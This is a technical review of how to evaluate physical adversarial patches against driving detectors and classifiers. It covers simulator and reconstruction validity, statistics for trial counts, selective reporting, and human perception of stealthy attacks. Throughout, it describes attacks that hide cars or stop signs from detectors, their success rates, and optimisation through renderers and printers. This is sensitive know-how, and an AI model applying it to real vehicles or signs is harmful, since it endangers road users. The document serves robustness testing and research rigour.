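System-level tests usually simulate collisions and missed stops, because staging them with real cars would be dangerous. Testers can also simulate images of a printed patch instead of photographing it. Software can produce thousands of views in identical light, while a photographer has to reposition the camera for each view as the sun moves. The simulated results are useful only if the model fails on simulated images in the same conditions as it does on photographs.

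Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real-world tests. They warn that a simulator can create false confidence by hiding failures that occur in reality, or false alarms by producing failures that don't. In a patch test, a simulator creates false confidence in the victim model if the attack works less well in simulation than in print.

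The main substitutes differ in how the patch enters the scene.

| Substitute | How the patch enters the scene | What the tester controls | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | As a surface texture, or pasted over a placeholder after rendering | Weather, sun, traffic, camera path | The printer, the real camera, any particular real place |
| Differentiable renderer | As the texture of a 3D model | Texture, shape, viewpoint, light | Complex weather, traffic, the printer, the real camera |
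| Reconstructed scene | As coloured points fixed to a surface in a 3D copy of a real place | Camera position, direction and zoom | New lighting, motion blur, printing errors |

### Simulators and differentiable renderers

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine. For their benchmark, Lian and colleagues imported attack patterns into the engine as textures on vehicles, people and signs, so they were shaded like the rest of the scene. They could then test clean, random and adversarial textures under exactly the same camera positions, weather and sun angles, which is practically impossible outdoors.

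Other testers add the pattern after rendering the scene. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engine renders a plain coloured placeholder, then software finds its corners and pastes the pattern over it. An error of a couple of pixels can make the patch look different from one frame to the next, although a real print would stay the same. The pasted pattern also doesn't respond properly to the light in the scene. *ALLUDE* presents this method as the usual practice, but the CARLA benchmark uses imported textures instead, so testers should report which method they used.

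An ordinary game engine can show what a texture looks like, but it can't tell an optimiser how to change the texture to weaken a detector. *FCA* (2021), a study of camouflage that covers a whole vehicle, used a differentiable renderer for this reason. If L is the loss that the attack tries to reduce, I is the image and T is the texture, then

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I × ∂I/∂T.

The detector provides the first factor on the right, and the renderer provides the second. With both, the optimiser can calculate how to recolour each part of the surface.

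A differentiable renderer handles curved surfaces and steep views better than a flat overlay because the pattern sits on a 3D model. But the background often comes from another source. *MetAdv* (2025), a testing platform for automated driving, uses a differentiable renderer for the adversarial texture and CARLA's own renderer for the surroundings. Combining two renderers can leave mismatches in shadows and reflections, and matching the overall colour doesn't necessarily fix them, as the earlier experiment with a coloured lamp showed. Phute and colleagues instead connected a differentiable renderer, Mitsuba 3, to Unreal Engine 5.

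### Testing an attack in the renderer that made it

Every renderer simplifies light and surfaces in its own way, for instance by smoothing distant textures too much or leaving out reflections. A pattern optimised through the renderer can depend on these simplifications, and a test in the same renderer won't reveal that dependence.

The choice of renderer affects the finished pattern. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) found that two newer renderers produced more effective camouflage than the one used in *FCA*. When the scoring also uses a simulator, such an improvement could come from greater realism or just from a closer match to that simulator.

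A sensible precaution is to make the attack in one renderer and test it in another. *MeshAdv* (2018) altered the shapes of objects using a differentiable renderer, then tested them in a separate photorealistic one with the same lighting and camera settings. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) reports no significant loss of effectiveness when its objects were moved between three renderers, so attacks don't always depend on the renderer used to make them. But all three renderers started from the same digital objects, so the result doesn't show how manufactured copies would perform.

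Phute and colleagues tested three published vehicle textures and a new one of their own on a simulated Audi. The table gives the average precision of the DETR detector, where 1 means it detects the car reliably and 0 means it misses the car. The first four columns use a fixed camera. The last column is the mean over four other camera paths at noon, and the camera moves in three of them.

| Texture | Clear noon | Light rain | Dusk | Night | Other camera paths |
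|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| *FCA* | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| New texture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The optimised texture hid the car in all nine weather and lighting conditions tested with the fixed camera. A random texture also lowered precision to 0.10 or less in five of the nine, so those five are weak evidence that the optimisation mattered. On the other camera paths, the optimised texture lowered precision by only 0.10 more than the random one.

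Two of the published textures had no effect at clear noon. The change of renderer may be partly responsible, but the detector and the way the texture wrapped around the car had changed too. Separating these causes would require testing the same texture, car and detector in both renderers.

In a larger experiment, Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, optimiser and detector. They excluded 14 in which the detector missed even the unaltered object, and the attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 (47%). They optimised and scored each texture in the same weather, so the success rate does not measure how well a texture painted on a real car would work as the weather changes.

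### Rebuilding a real scene

*AdvScene*, a test method from May 2026, reconstructs a real place so that testers can control the camera. The researchers first take many photographs of the scene without a patch. Software works out where each photograph was taken and represents the scene as 3D Gaussians, which are soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. The software adjusts the blobs until they blend together to reproduce the photographs. It can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a picture.

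Next, the researchers choose one view, called the anchor view, and use an existing attack method to make a flat patch for it. This gives them an image of the scene with the patch in it and a mask that marks the patch's outline.

Transferring the flat patch into three dimensions is difficult because many arrangements of blobs look the same from the anchor view. A layer floating in front of a sign could look right from there but appear to slide off the sign when the camera moves. The software therefore recolours blobs already on the sign's surface, without moving them, and adds new ones for the patch's finer detail. It fits a plane to the front of the sign, places the new blobs on that plane and limits how far they can move. It also checks other camera positions so the patch doesn't spill into the rest of the scene.

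Without the new blobs, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Without the surface constraints, it fell slightly to 0.115, but the depth error from other positions rose from 0.124 to 0.135. A patch can therefore look more accurate from the anchor view while its geometry gets worse.

Finally, the software renders the patched scene from new positions and runs the victim model on the images. The researchers estimate the patch's operational envelope by sampling viewing conditions and reporting the success rate in each group of similar conditions.

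The blobs take their colours from the digital patch, so the method doesn't simulate printing errors. It also leaves out changes in lighting, weather and shadows, as well as motion blur, glossy surfaces and the camera's processing.

### Comparing renders with photographs

To validate the method, the researchers reconstructed seven scenes with one target each. The targets were three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. The researchers printed each patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions, averaging about 305 images per scene. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. They used the same classifier to make and score the patches, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong class.

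They also tested a flat overlay, using software to warp the patch to fit each view and paste it onto a render of the clean scene. The overlay and the reconstructed patch had the same background, so they differed only in how the patch was added to the scene.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0 to 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
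| Under 1 m | 15 to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | 0 to 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15 to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | 0 to 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15 to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All images | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

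Within 3 metres, the reconstructed patch's success rate stayed within about 5 percentage points of the printed patch's. The overlay matched the print far less closely in close, steep views, where it succeeded in 59.85% of images and the print in 0.19%. The researchers attribute this to the overlay keeping too much of its front-on appearance. An overlay with accurate perspective should also become narrow in a steep view, so part of the error may come from how they warped it. Aligning the overlay's corners with those of a mounted print would test this.

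A steep angle alone can't explain why the printed patch failed at close range, because at the same angles it succeeded in 66.89% of photographs taken from 1 to 3 metres. The photographs taken at close range and steep angles may have been mostly of objects on which the patch was weak. Results for each object would show whether they were.

Beyond 3 metres, the reconstructed patch was 17 points more successful than the print when viewed nearly head-on and 15 points more successful at wider angles, so a tester relying on it would risk a false alarm. The researchers suggest that errors in the reconstruction and in the camera's estimated position matter more when the object is small in the image. The overlay was closer to the print at this range, but it understated the attack's success, so a tester relying on it would risk false confidence.

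### Why 99.30% agreement isn't enough

The researchers measure agreement as 1 − |R − P|, where R is the success rate in the renders and P is the rate in the photographs. Over all images, the rates differ by 0.70 percentage points, so agreement is 99.30%. But the reconstructed patch succeeded less often than the photographed one in three of the eight bins and more often in the other five, and these differences partly cancel in the overall rates. With each bin weighted equally, the average absolute difference is 6.3 points.

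The problem is even clearer with the overlay, which had 93.54% overall agreement despite being wrong by nearly 60 points in one bin. Its rates were too high in two bins and too low in six. Overall agreement also depends on how many photographs fall in each bin, so taking more pictures from beyond 3 metres would probably have lowered the reconstruction's agreement.

Even a perfect match in every bin wouldn't show that the renders and photographs agree image by image. Suppose a printed patch succeeds in 45 of 100 photographs and the rendered patch in 46 of the 100 matching renders. The formula gives 99% agreement in each of these cases:

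| Outcome for each pair | Best possible match | Unrelated results | Worst possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| Only the print succeeds | 0 | 24 | 45 |
| Only the render succeeds | 1 | 25 | 46 |
| Neither succeeds | 54 | 30 | 9 |
| Pairs that agree | 99% | 51% | 9% |

Any of the three is enough for a tester who only wants the average success rate, but finding out where the attack works requires something close to the first. The *AdvScene* validation had matched pairs but reports only rates, so it supports the exact shape of an envelope less strongly than its overall agreement suggests. Publishing the four counts for each bin would settle the question.

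### Larger sweeps and lopsided envelopes

The researchers then used the method on 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of object photographs taken from many sides, and 28 traffic-sign scenes from Waymo's driving data. For each scene, they varied nine aspects of the view, including the camera's distance, direction and zoom. They used 91 values for each aspect and three slightly different versions of each value, which gave 2,457 views per scene.

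On CO3D, the targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and became much less successful as the camera moved away or turned. Rolling the camera, which rotates the image but leaves the patch about the same size, had less effect. Attacks designed to produce any wrong class or to hide an object worked over a wider range of views.

The Waymo envelopes were asymmetric. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the anchor view already showed the sign at an angle. Moving the camera one way from there could make the sign more oblique or push it towards the edge of the image, but moving it the other way did not have the same effect. A sweep that tests only one side and assumes symmetry could therefore miss views in which the attack works. The envelopes also differed between the two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, for the same movements.

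These sweeps varied one factor at a time, so they don't map combinations such as a view that is both distant and steep. The Waymo results are also less certain than those for nearby objects. The researchers had no photographs of printed patches in the Waymo scenes, and their validation used a classifier, not the detectors they tested there. A car's camera usually sees a roadside sign from well over 3 metres away, which is where the validation found the largest errors. The lopsided shape makes geometric sense, but its exact boundaries need to be checked physically.

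The method was also used to compare ways of making patches. Patches optimised without EOT almost never worked away from the anchor view, and including changes in geometry helped the most. Changing the weight of the non-printability score made little difference, but the renders keep the digital colours without simulating printing, so this result doesn't show that the score is useless.

When the researchers moved targeted patches to other CO3D scenes containing the same type of object, the success rate fell almost to what it was without a patch. An envelope measured with a patch on one book, for example, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same patch performs on another book.

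### Other comparisons with the real world

Few studies test the same printed attack in a simulator and in matched photographs. Shrestha and colleagues tried this with their decals on toy cars, but took too few photographs to measure the gap between the two. They estimate that measuring a rate as low as the simulated one would take about 100 suitable pairs of clean and patched photographs, and they had 21 within the simulated range of heights.

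The clean photographs showed a clearer mismatch. One model that labels images pixel by pixel located the unpatched vehicle well enough for an attack test in 1,800 of 2,534 simulated images, but in only 5 of 24 photographs. The detector that Shrestha and colleagues used for the physical test found the vehicle in 23 of the 24, so the photographs were suitable for testing the detector but almost useless for testing the pixel-labelling model. They recommend checking before the photography session that a model can locate the unpatched vehicle.

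Toy cars can also substitute for real ones. Shrinking the car and the camera distance by the same factor preserves the car's size in the image, but it doesn't reproduce full-size materials, the air between a drone and the ground, or the drone's movement.

Recent generative simulators create driving video with a neural network instead of a hand-built 3D scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) starts from one camera image and a simplified map of the road and traffic, then generates new frames as a simulated car moves. The paper compares four driving models on 501 scenes, using both this simulator and NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes from 3D Gaussians. The models ranked in the same order in both simulators by collisions and departures from the road.

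That is useful evidence for comparing driving models, but NuRec is another simulator, not a road test. Three of the four driving models were versions of the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their ranking isn't very surprising. The comparison didn't include adversarial patches. A generative simulator has to redraw a patch in every frame, and small changes to the patch's pattern could weaken the attack even if the video looks realistic.

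Basant and colleagues also found that NuRec's video quality fell sharply as the simulated car moved away from the recorded route, while their own simulator's stayed much steadier. Patch tests in a reconstructed scene are therefore likely to be less reliable far from the original camera positions.

Measures of video quality can't replace a comparison of attack results in simulation and in physical tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) evaluates generated driving scenes with FID and FVD, which compare the overall statistics of generated and real images or videos. A simulator can score well on both and still blur the few hundred pixels that contain a patch. "Adversarial" can also be misleading in this field. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), which describes another generative test platform, uses it to refer to the movements of surrounding vehicles.

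### When a proxy can replace physical trials

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% report some kind of validation or measurement. Only 61 of the studies report more than one of four types of measure: what the sensors record, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. The reviewers conclude that the evidence has to match the claim. A simulator with realistic images can still be wrong about whether a patch will fool a detector, and even a matching detection rate doesn't establish that a car will stop.

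A reasonable rule for patch tests is that a proxy can replace physical trials only in conditions where its results have already matched those from photographs of printed patches. The results should match within a margin chosen beforehand, for the same victim model and type of attack, and for the bare object and a control patch as well. The tester should not have optimised the patch in the proxy's renderer. If the claim concerns particular views, the results must agree on individual images as well as in overall rates.

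If simulated success rates had to be within 10 percentage points of the physical ones, the reconstructed patches in the *AdvScene* validation would pass in all six bins within 3 metres and fail in both bins beyond it. The flat overlay would pass in only one of the eight bins. On this evidence, a tester could use the reconstruction with the same classifier to estimate average success rates for similar patches, objects and viewing conditions within 3 metres. The evidence wouldn't justify replacing road tests of a sign detector.

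A proxy that fails this test can still help a tester decide which patches to print, because it only needs to rank them in roughly the right order. The tester can check the ranking by printing and testing a few patches from the top, middle and bottom. Testing only the top-ranked patches would not reveal strong ones that the proxy had ranked too low.

Even a validated proxy needs occasional checks, because a new patch may have finer detail or different colours. For each new batch, the tester can photograph a random sample of the simulated conditions and some extra conditions near the edge of the envelope, where small errors are most likely to turn a success into a failure. The tester should report the extra photographs separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error.

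## How many trials are needed and how to report them

Driving past a patched sign once and recording 1,000 frames counts as one trial of the attack, because the frames share the same print, camera, day and path. If the sign hangs slightly crooked, it is crooked in every frame. The number of trials depends on what the tester repeated, and each kind of repetition supports a different claim.

### What to repeat

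An optimisation seed is the number that fixes the optimiser's random choices, so two seeds usually give two different patches from the same method.

| What the tester repeats | What changes between repeats | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frames within a run | Sensor noise, small changes of view | The result was steady during that run |
| Runs | Speed, exact path, passing clouds | This print works on this route |
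| Prints | Ink, paper, cutting, mounting | The pattern still works when someone prints it again |
| Optimisation seeds | The optimiser's random choices | The method reliably produces working patches |
| Sites and days | Background, weather, sun | The attack works beyond one place and time |
| Victim models | Architecture and training | The attack works on other models |

Repeating the optimisation with more seeds changed one of the main findings by Shrestha and colleagues. With one run for each palette, the decal made with the printer's real colours beat the one made with an idealised palette on all six models that assign each pixel a class from a fixed list. After two more seeds for each palette, it still won on only three of the six. On two others the results were too close to tell which decal was better, and on the last the idealised palette's decal won.

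Repeating the optimisation with different seeds doesn't measure how much success varies between prints or between physical runs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* compares four seeds and finds similar results for all of them, but it tests them only on edited images.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, notes that when results vary mostly between sites, adding sites may help more than adding seeds. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another robotics review, a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however often they tried each one. The same reasoning applies to adversarial patches. With S sites and R runs at each, the standard error of the average success rate is √(σₛ²/S + σᵣ²/(SR)), where σₛ is the standard deviation between sites and σᵣ is the standard deviation between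 runs at one site. If these are 20 and 10 percentage points, twenty runs split between two sites give a standard error of about 14 points, while twenty runs split between ten sites give about 7.

### Intervals for a handful of runs

The same success rate can come from very different numbers of evaluations, so *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robots, recommends that researchers also report how many they ran. A 95% confidence interval shows how the number of evaluations affects uncertainty about the true rate. If the whole test were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

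If the runs are independent, the tester can calculate an exact 95% confidence interval from the counts alone. Suppose an attack succeeds in all three runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is p³. The lower limit is the value of p at which p³ = 2.5%, or about 29%, and the upper limit is 100%. If all three runs fail, the same calculation with 1 − p in place of p gives an interval from 0 to about 71%.

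| Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 12% |

When an attack never succeeds, testers often report only a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate. After n runs, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. No successes in 30 runs gives a limit of about 10%. The 13.3% limit for the decals on toy cars comes from the exact formula with 21 trials. The formula assumes independent trials, so the real limit is higher if several of the photographs show the same toy car.

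Comparing two attacks takes many more runs than showing that one of them works. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, reports that ten trials give a confidence interval of about 30 points either way when the true success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials to separate policies that differ by less than 10 points. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 356 independent trials of each. The same calculation gives about 20 trials of each for distinguishing 10% from 50%. A small test can therefore show that a strong patch beats a control patch, but it can rarely show which of two strong patches is better.

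### Three runs per car

Wang and colleagues tested printed attacks on four production cars and ran each combination of attack, sign and car three times. They describe this as more rigorous than earlier tests on commercial cars, which tried each attack once. It is more rigorous, since one success in one run gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

They also write that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for single combinations, because each one either always succeeded or always failed and so had zero variance. Zero variance rules out tests that divide by a standard deviation, such as the t-test, but an exact confidence interval can still be calculated. The interval is 29% to 100% for each combination that always succeeded and 0 to 71% for each that always failed, so some of the apparent failures could be attacks that work fairly often.

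An exact test can also compare the attacked sign with the clean one. Suppose a car displays the clean sign in three runs out of three and the attacked sign in none out of three. If the attack made no difference, the three displays could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways. In two of those, all three fall in the runs of one sign, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. That is the lowest value possible with three runs of each sign, but four of each can give 2/70, or 0.03. The team needed over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, so a fourth run of each sign would have added roughly 40 minutes per car.

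Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed the results, partly because each approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They are probably right if the extra runs use the same prints on the same afternoon. They also object that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. If the runs were spread over several days, with every sign tested in each block, the changing light would add useful variation.

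### A thousand frames from ten runs

Frames from one run are usually alike, and the within-run correlation, ρ, measures how much. It is the share of the variation in frame results that comes from differences between runs. It equals 1 if every run succeeds or fails throughout, and 0 if frames from the same run are no more alike than frames from different runs. For k runs of m frames, the effective sample size is

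km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Ten runs of 100 frames, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same run, give 1,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 20 independent frames. A faster camera would barely help, because the effective sample can't exceed the number of runs divided by the correlation, which is 20. Five frames from each run would give about 17. Twenty runs of 50 frames would give about 39 from the same 1,000 frames.

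The tester can skip the formula and treat each run as one observation. In this invented example, a car passes two patched signs in each of ten blocks and records 100 frames per pass. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 98 | 8 | 80 | 95 | 20 | 97 | 60 | 88 | 16 | 78 | 64 |
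| Patch B | 84 | 4 | 55 | 90 | 17 | 70 | 63 | 62 | 14 | 61 | 52 |
| A minus B | 14 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 27 | −3 | 26 | 2 | 17 | 12 |

A run-level bootstrap draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. For patch A, this gives about 42% to 84%. Treating the 1,000 frames as independent would give 61% to 67%, which is far too narrow.

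To compare the patches, the tester draws whole blocks, which keeps the two passes in each block together. The interval for A's advantage is then about 5 to 19 points. Drawing each patch's runs separately would widen it to roughly −16 to +39 points, and the difference would seem to be due to chance. Pairing narrows the interval because both patches did badly in blocks 2, 5 and 9, perhaps because of the light, and subtracting one patch's result from the other's within each block removes the effects they share.

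The bootstrap works poorly when there are very few runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, gives a similar warning about other methods that adjust for dependence within runs. For the bootstrap in their simulated tests, Shrestha and colleagues correctly drew vehicles instead of images, but they had only three. One draw in nine consists of the same vehicle three times, so the interval runs from the weakest vehicle's result to the strongest's. They call such intervals conservative because an effect has to appear on all three vehicles before the interval excludes zero. But the intervals are too narrow for conclusions about vehicles in general. Three vehicles picked at random all fall on the same side of the median vehicle a quarter of the time, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the median result only 75% of the time.

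A tester can compare victim models by running them all on the same recordings, so that differences in light and speed can't explain a difference between the models. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test, though without patches. A rule-based program drove a van on six passes with a pedestrian dummy and three without, and the researchers then ran every version of their model on the nine recordings. The test still has only nine runs, and the recordings can't show where the van would have gone under each model's control.

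### Choosing which results to show

These calculations assume that the tester reports every run. Suppose someone prints 20 patches that each truly succeed in 30% of runs, tests each one ten times and publishes only the best result. On average, the published rate will be about 58%.

Published work often involves this kind of selection. *The Outline of Deception* printed only the altered signs that had transferred best between models, so its physical transfer rates of 43% to 52% apply only to its strongest examples. The two new patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* came from a grid of up to 216 combinations of settings. All the patches used one fixed seed, so a good score could be due to a good setting or a favorable seed.

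Video makes it easy to select only the successful runs. A patch that works in half of all runs has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all of three runs chosen beforehand. If the tester films ten runs, there is a 51% chance that they include three successes in a row. *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on driving systems built around models that take both images and text, displays ten real scenes and then illustrates the attack in four "representative" ones, so readers can't tell from those pictures what happened in the other six.

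Failures can also go unreported. Bagley and colleagues criticise earlier work for presenting "isolated success cases", but they left out their own physical tests on other detectors because the results were "not good enough to be reported". They deserve credit for saying so, because most readers would otherwise have assumed that nobody had run the tests. The paper does give numbers for how the patches transferred on edited images, where they did fairly well against several detectors. Anyone averaging published physical transfer rates would have to leave out the unreported physical results, and the average would be too high.

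Tuning a patch on the test scene has a similar effect. If a tester moves the patch, enlarges it or changes the lamp until the detector fails, the success rate in that room partly measures the tester's persistence. Biton and colleagues deliberately tune on the test scene, using a projector to adjust the pattern in the same scene where they score it. This suits an attacker who can set up a projector beside a parked car, but it doesn't measure how well a finished pattern works elsewhere. Measuring that would require fixing the pattern and testing it in a new scene.

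### Eight recent papers

The next table covers physical tests in eight papers from 2025 and 2026. The test of production cars counts as 2025 because its conference was in February of that year. The papers are not a random sample, so the table can't show how common any practice is in the field.

| Paper | Repetition | Interval for physical success | Physical comparison | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
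| Wang and colleagues | 3 runs per combination, 4 cars | None; significance test for the overall rate | Clean signs, also 3 runs each | Lists every combination |
| Biton and colleagues | 1 run for each of 81 sets of conditions; 3 per cup colour | None; box plots and p-values | Clean objects | Shows weak conditions |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 drives per scenario, 2 cars | None | One earlier attack, in a separate outdoor test | Gives weak results at night |
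| Bagley and colleagues | 6 cut-outs; number of recordings not given | None | Black screen and random noise | Shows some, openly omits transfer |
| *The Outline of Deception* | 18 photographs per sign category | None | Clean prints | Gives rates by distance and model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not given | None | Pictures without the patch | None described |
| Woo and Lee | 7,351 frames, 3 cars, 2 sites | None | Frames without a patch | Lists weak results |
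| Shrestha and colleagues | 21 trials | Exact upper limit | Clean photograph in each pair | Reports no successes |

The largest number in the table, 7,351 frames, comes from three cars and two sites, so it is weak evidence about cars or places in general. Woo and Lee acknowledge this limitation.

Better reporting would have taken little effort in some cases. If the 97% success rate that Ma and colleagues give for production cars comes from three scenarios of ten drives each, the attack succeeded in 29 of 30 drives, with an exact interval from 83% to just under 100%. That is still a strong result, although drives in the same car on the same afternoon are not fully independent. Stating the counts for each car and sign would let readers calculate the interval themselves.

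A high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Biton and colleagues found no significant effect of room lighting on their projected patches (p = 0.33) and concluded that the method is robust to lighting. They found no significant effect of projector strength either (p = 0.09), yet concluded that stronger projectors improve the attack. The median fall in confidence was 12.7% at 100 lux and 8.9% at 400 lux, and a confidence interval for that difference would show whether the data rule out a large effect of lighting.

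### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Before the test, the tester writes down the claim, what counts as a successful run, and the smallest attack gain that would matter. The tester can use a few pilot runs, which don't count towards the result, to check that the detector finds the clean sign and that the recording works. The tester also chooses the patch at this stage, preferably in a different place from the test, and doesn't change it afterwards.

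Suppose a tester wants to show that one printed pattern hides a stop sign, and expects misses in about 10% of runs with a control patch and 50% with the adversarial one. Detecting that difference requires about 20 independent runs with each patch. Runs at the same site are not independent, so the tester multiplies that number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of runs per site and ρ is the correlation between them. With six runs per site and a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 30 runs with each patch.

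Five sites, three copies of each print and two days give 30 blocks. With the usual three passes per block (clean sign, control patch and adversarial patch), that makes 90 passes. Wang and colleagues needed about three minutes per pass, so the driving would take about four and a half hours, plus travel between sites. This design supports a claim about one pattern on one detector. A claim about the method would require patches from several seeds, and a claim about detectors would require several victim models, which can often share the same recordings.

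The tester should also decide beforehand when to discard a run, for example if a lorry blocks the sign or the camera stops recording, and apply that rule before looking at the detector's output. Adding runs because the result is nearly significant, or stopping because it looks good, makes the usual interval misleading. Testers who want to stop early can use a sequential test, which sets the stopping rule in advance and accounts for repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes one that cut the number of robot trials by up to 32%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that a sequential test still has to account for dependence within runs.

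The published results should include every block's outcome and list any discarded runs with the reasons for discarding them. If rain ends a planned 30-block test after 21 blocks, the tester reports those 21 with their wider interval and explains why the other nine are missing.

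## Measuring whether people notice the attack

An attack that hides a stop sign from cameras may not last long if people notice it and report the sign. Papers often call their attacks stealthy for this reason, but the word covers several properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Question to ask people | Comparison object |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see the change | Which of these two signs did someone alter? | The same sign unaltered, from the same printer |
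| The change looks natural | How natural does this sign look? | Signs with ordinary stickers, dirt or wear |
| The change doesn't arouse suspicion | What do you think happened to this sign? | The same ordinary signs, shown to people who don't know about the attack |
| People still recognise the object | What does this sign tell drivers to do? | A clean sign |

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) criticises earlier research on altered handwritten digits, which concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation" because they still named the digits correctly. People can recognise a digit that is visibly damaged, so naming it correctly doesn't show that they failed to notice the change.

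In an appearing attack, people should not recognise the object that the detector reports. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people, and 21% thought the false stop-sign poster was a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. They also asked whether each image was "likely to appear in daily life", which avoids hinting at an attack, and 41% said the poster was. But they didn't ask this about an ordinary poster or a real sign, so it's unclear whether 41% is high or low.

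### Pixel limits and printed pictures

The usual digital measure of visibility is the largest change to any pixel, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of pixel i before and after the alteration. Another common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of the two images. Both are calculated from the digital files, but people see the printed version, where printing errors can be larger than the alteration.

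Neither measure accounts for how far away the viewer is. A person with normal eyesight can resolve details as small as about one sixtieth of a degree, so the 7.8-millimetre cells of the two-metre roof decal start to blend at about 27 metres. A large, faint blotch could remain visible much farther away, even if its largest pixel change were smaller than the decal's.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, compared several such measures with drivers' reactions in virtual reality. Participants rode in a simulated self-driving car past stop signs, one of which had one of eight adversarial alterations, and could take control at any time. Larger alterations should have seemed more abnormal, but three measures of their size correlated negatively with the drivers' abnormality ratings, from −0.25 to −0.39. With only eight altered signs, correlations this weak could easily be chance, but they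 don't support using the measures in place of people.

Scores on a measure that tries to account for human vision do not always match how drivers react. The pattern from *SLAP* scored 1.0 and an attack that imitates a shadow scored at most 0.21, yet 81% of drivers took control at the shadow and 52% at the *SLAP* pattern. One driver thought the shadow was a big black hole and that the sign might be broken.

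In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) made printed attacks with very small pixel changes by including the printer and camera in the optimisation. They altered six ImageNet pictures. At each optimisation step, they printed the current versions, photographed them with a handheld iPhone, used printed markers to straighten and crop the photographs, and ran a classifier on them.

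The optimiser relies on how changing each pixel in the file affects the classifier's output, but it can't calculate this through a real printer and camera. Xu and colleagues therefore treated the photograph as x + δ + C, where x is the original picture, δ is the alteration, and C is the error added by printing and photographing. They held C constant during each step, which let them adjust each pixel in the file according to how the matching pixel in the photograph affected the classifier's output. The table shows the results when no pixel could change by more than 4 levels out of 255.

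| Version | Correct on image files | Correct on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Optimised on files alone | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Optimised through printer and camera | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The method requires each pixel in the file to line up with the same pixel in the cropped photograph. If the crop is off by one pixel, the optimiser may adjust the wrong pixels. Some of the crops were imperfect, which Xu and colleagues suggest is one reason their printed attacks remained weaker than digital ones. They also scored the prints with the same printer and phone they had used for optimisation, so the result doesn't show that the prints would work at an angle or through another camera. They tested patches with similar pixel limits only in the CARLA simulator.

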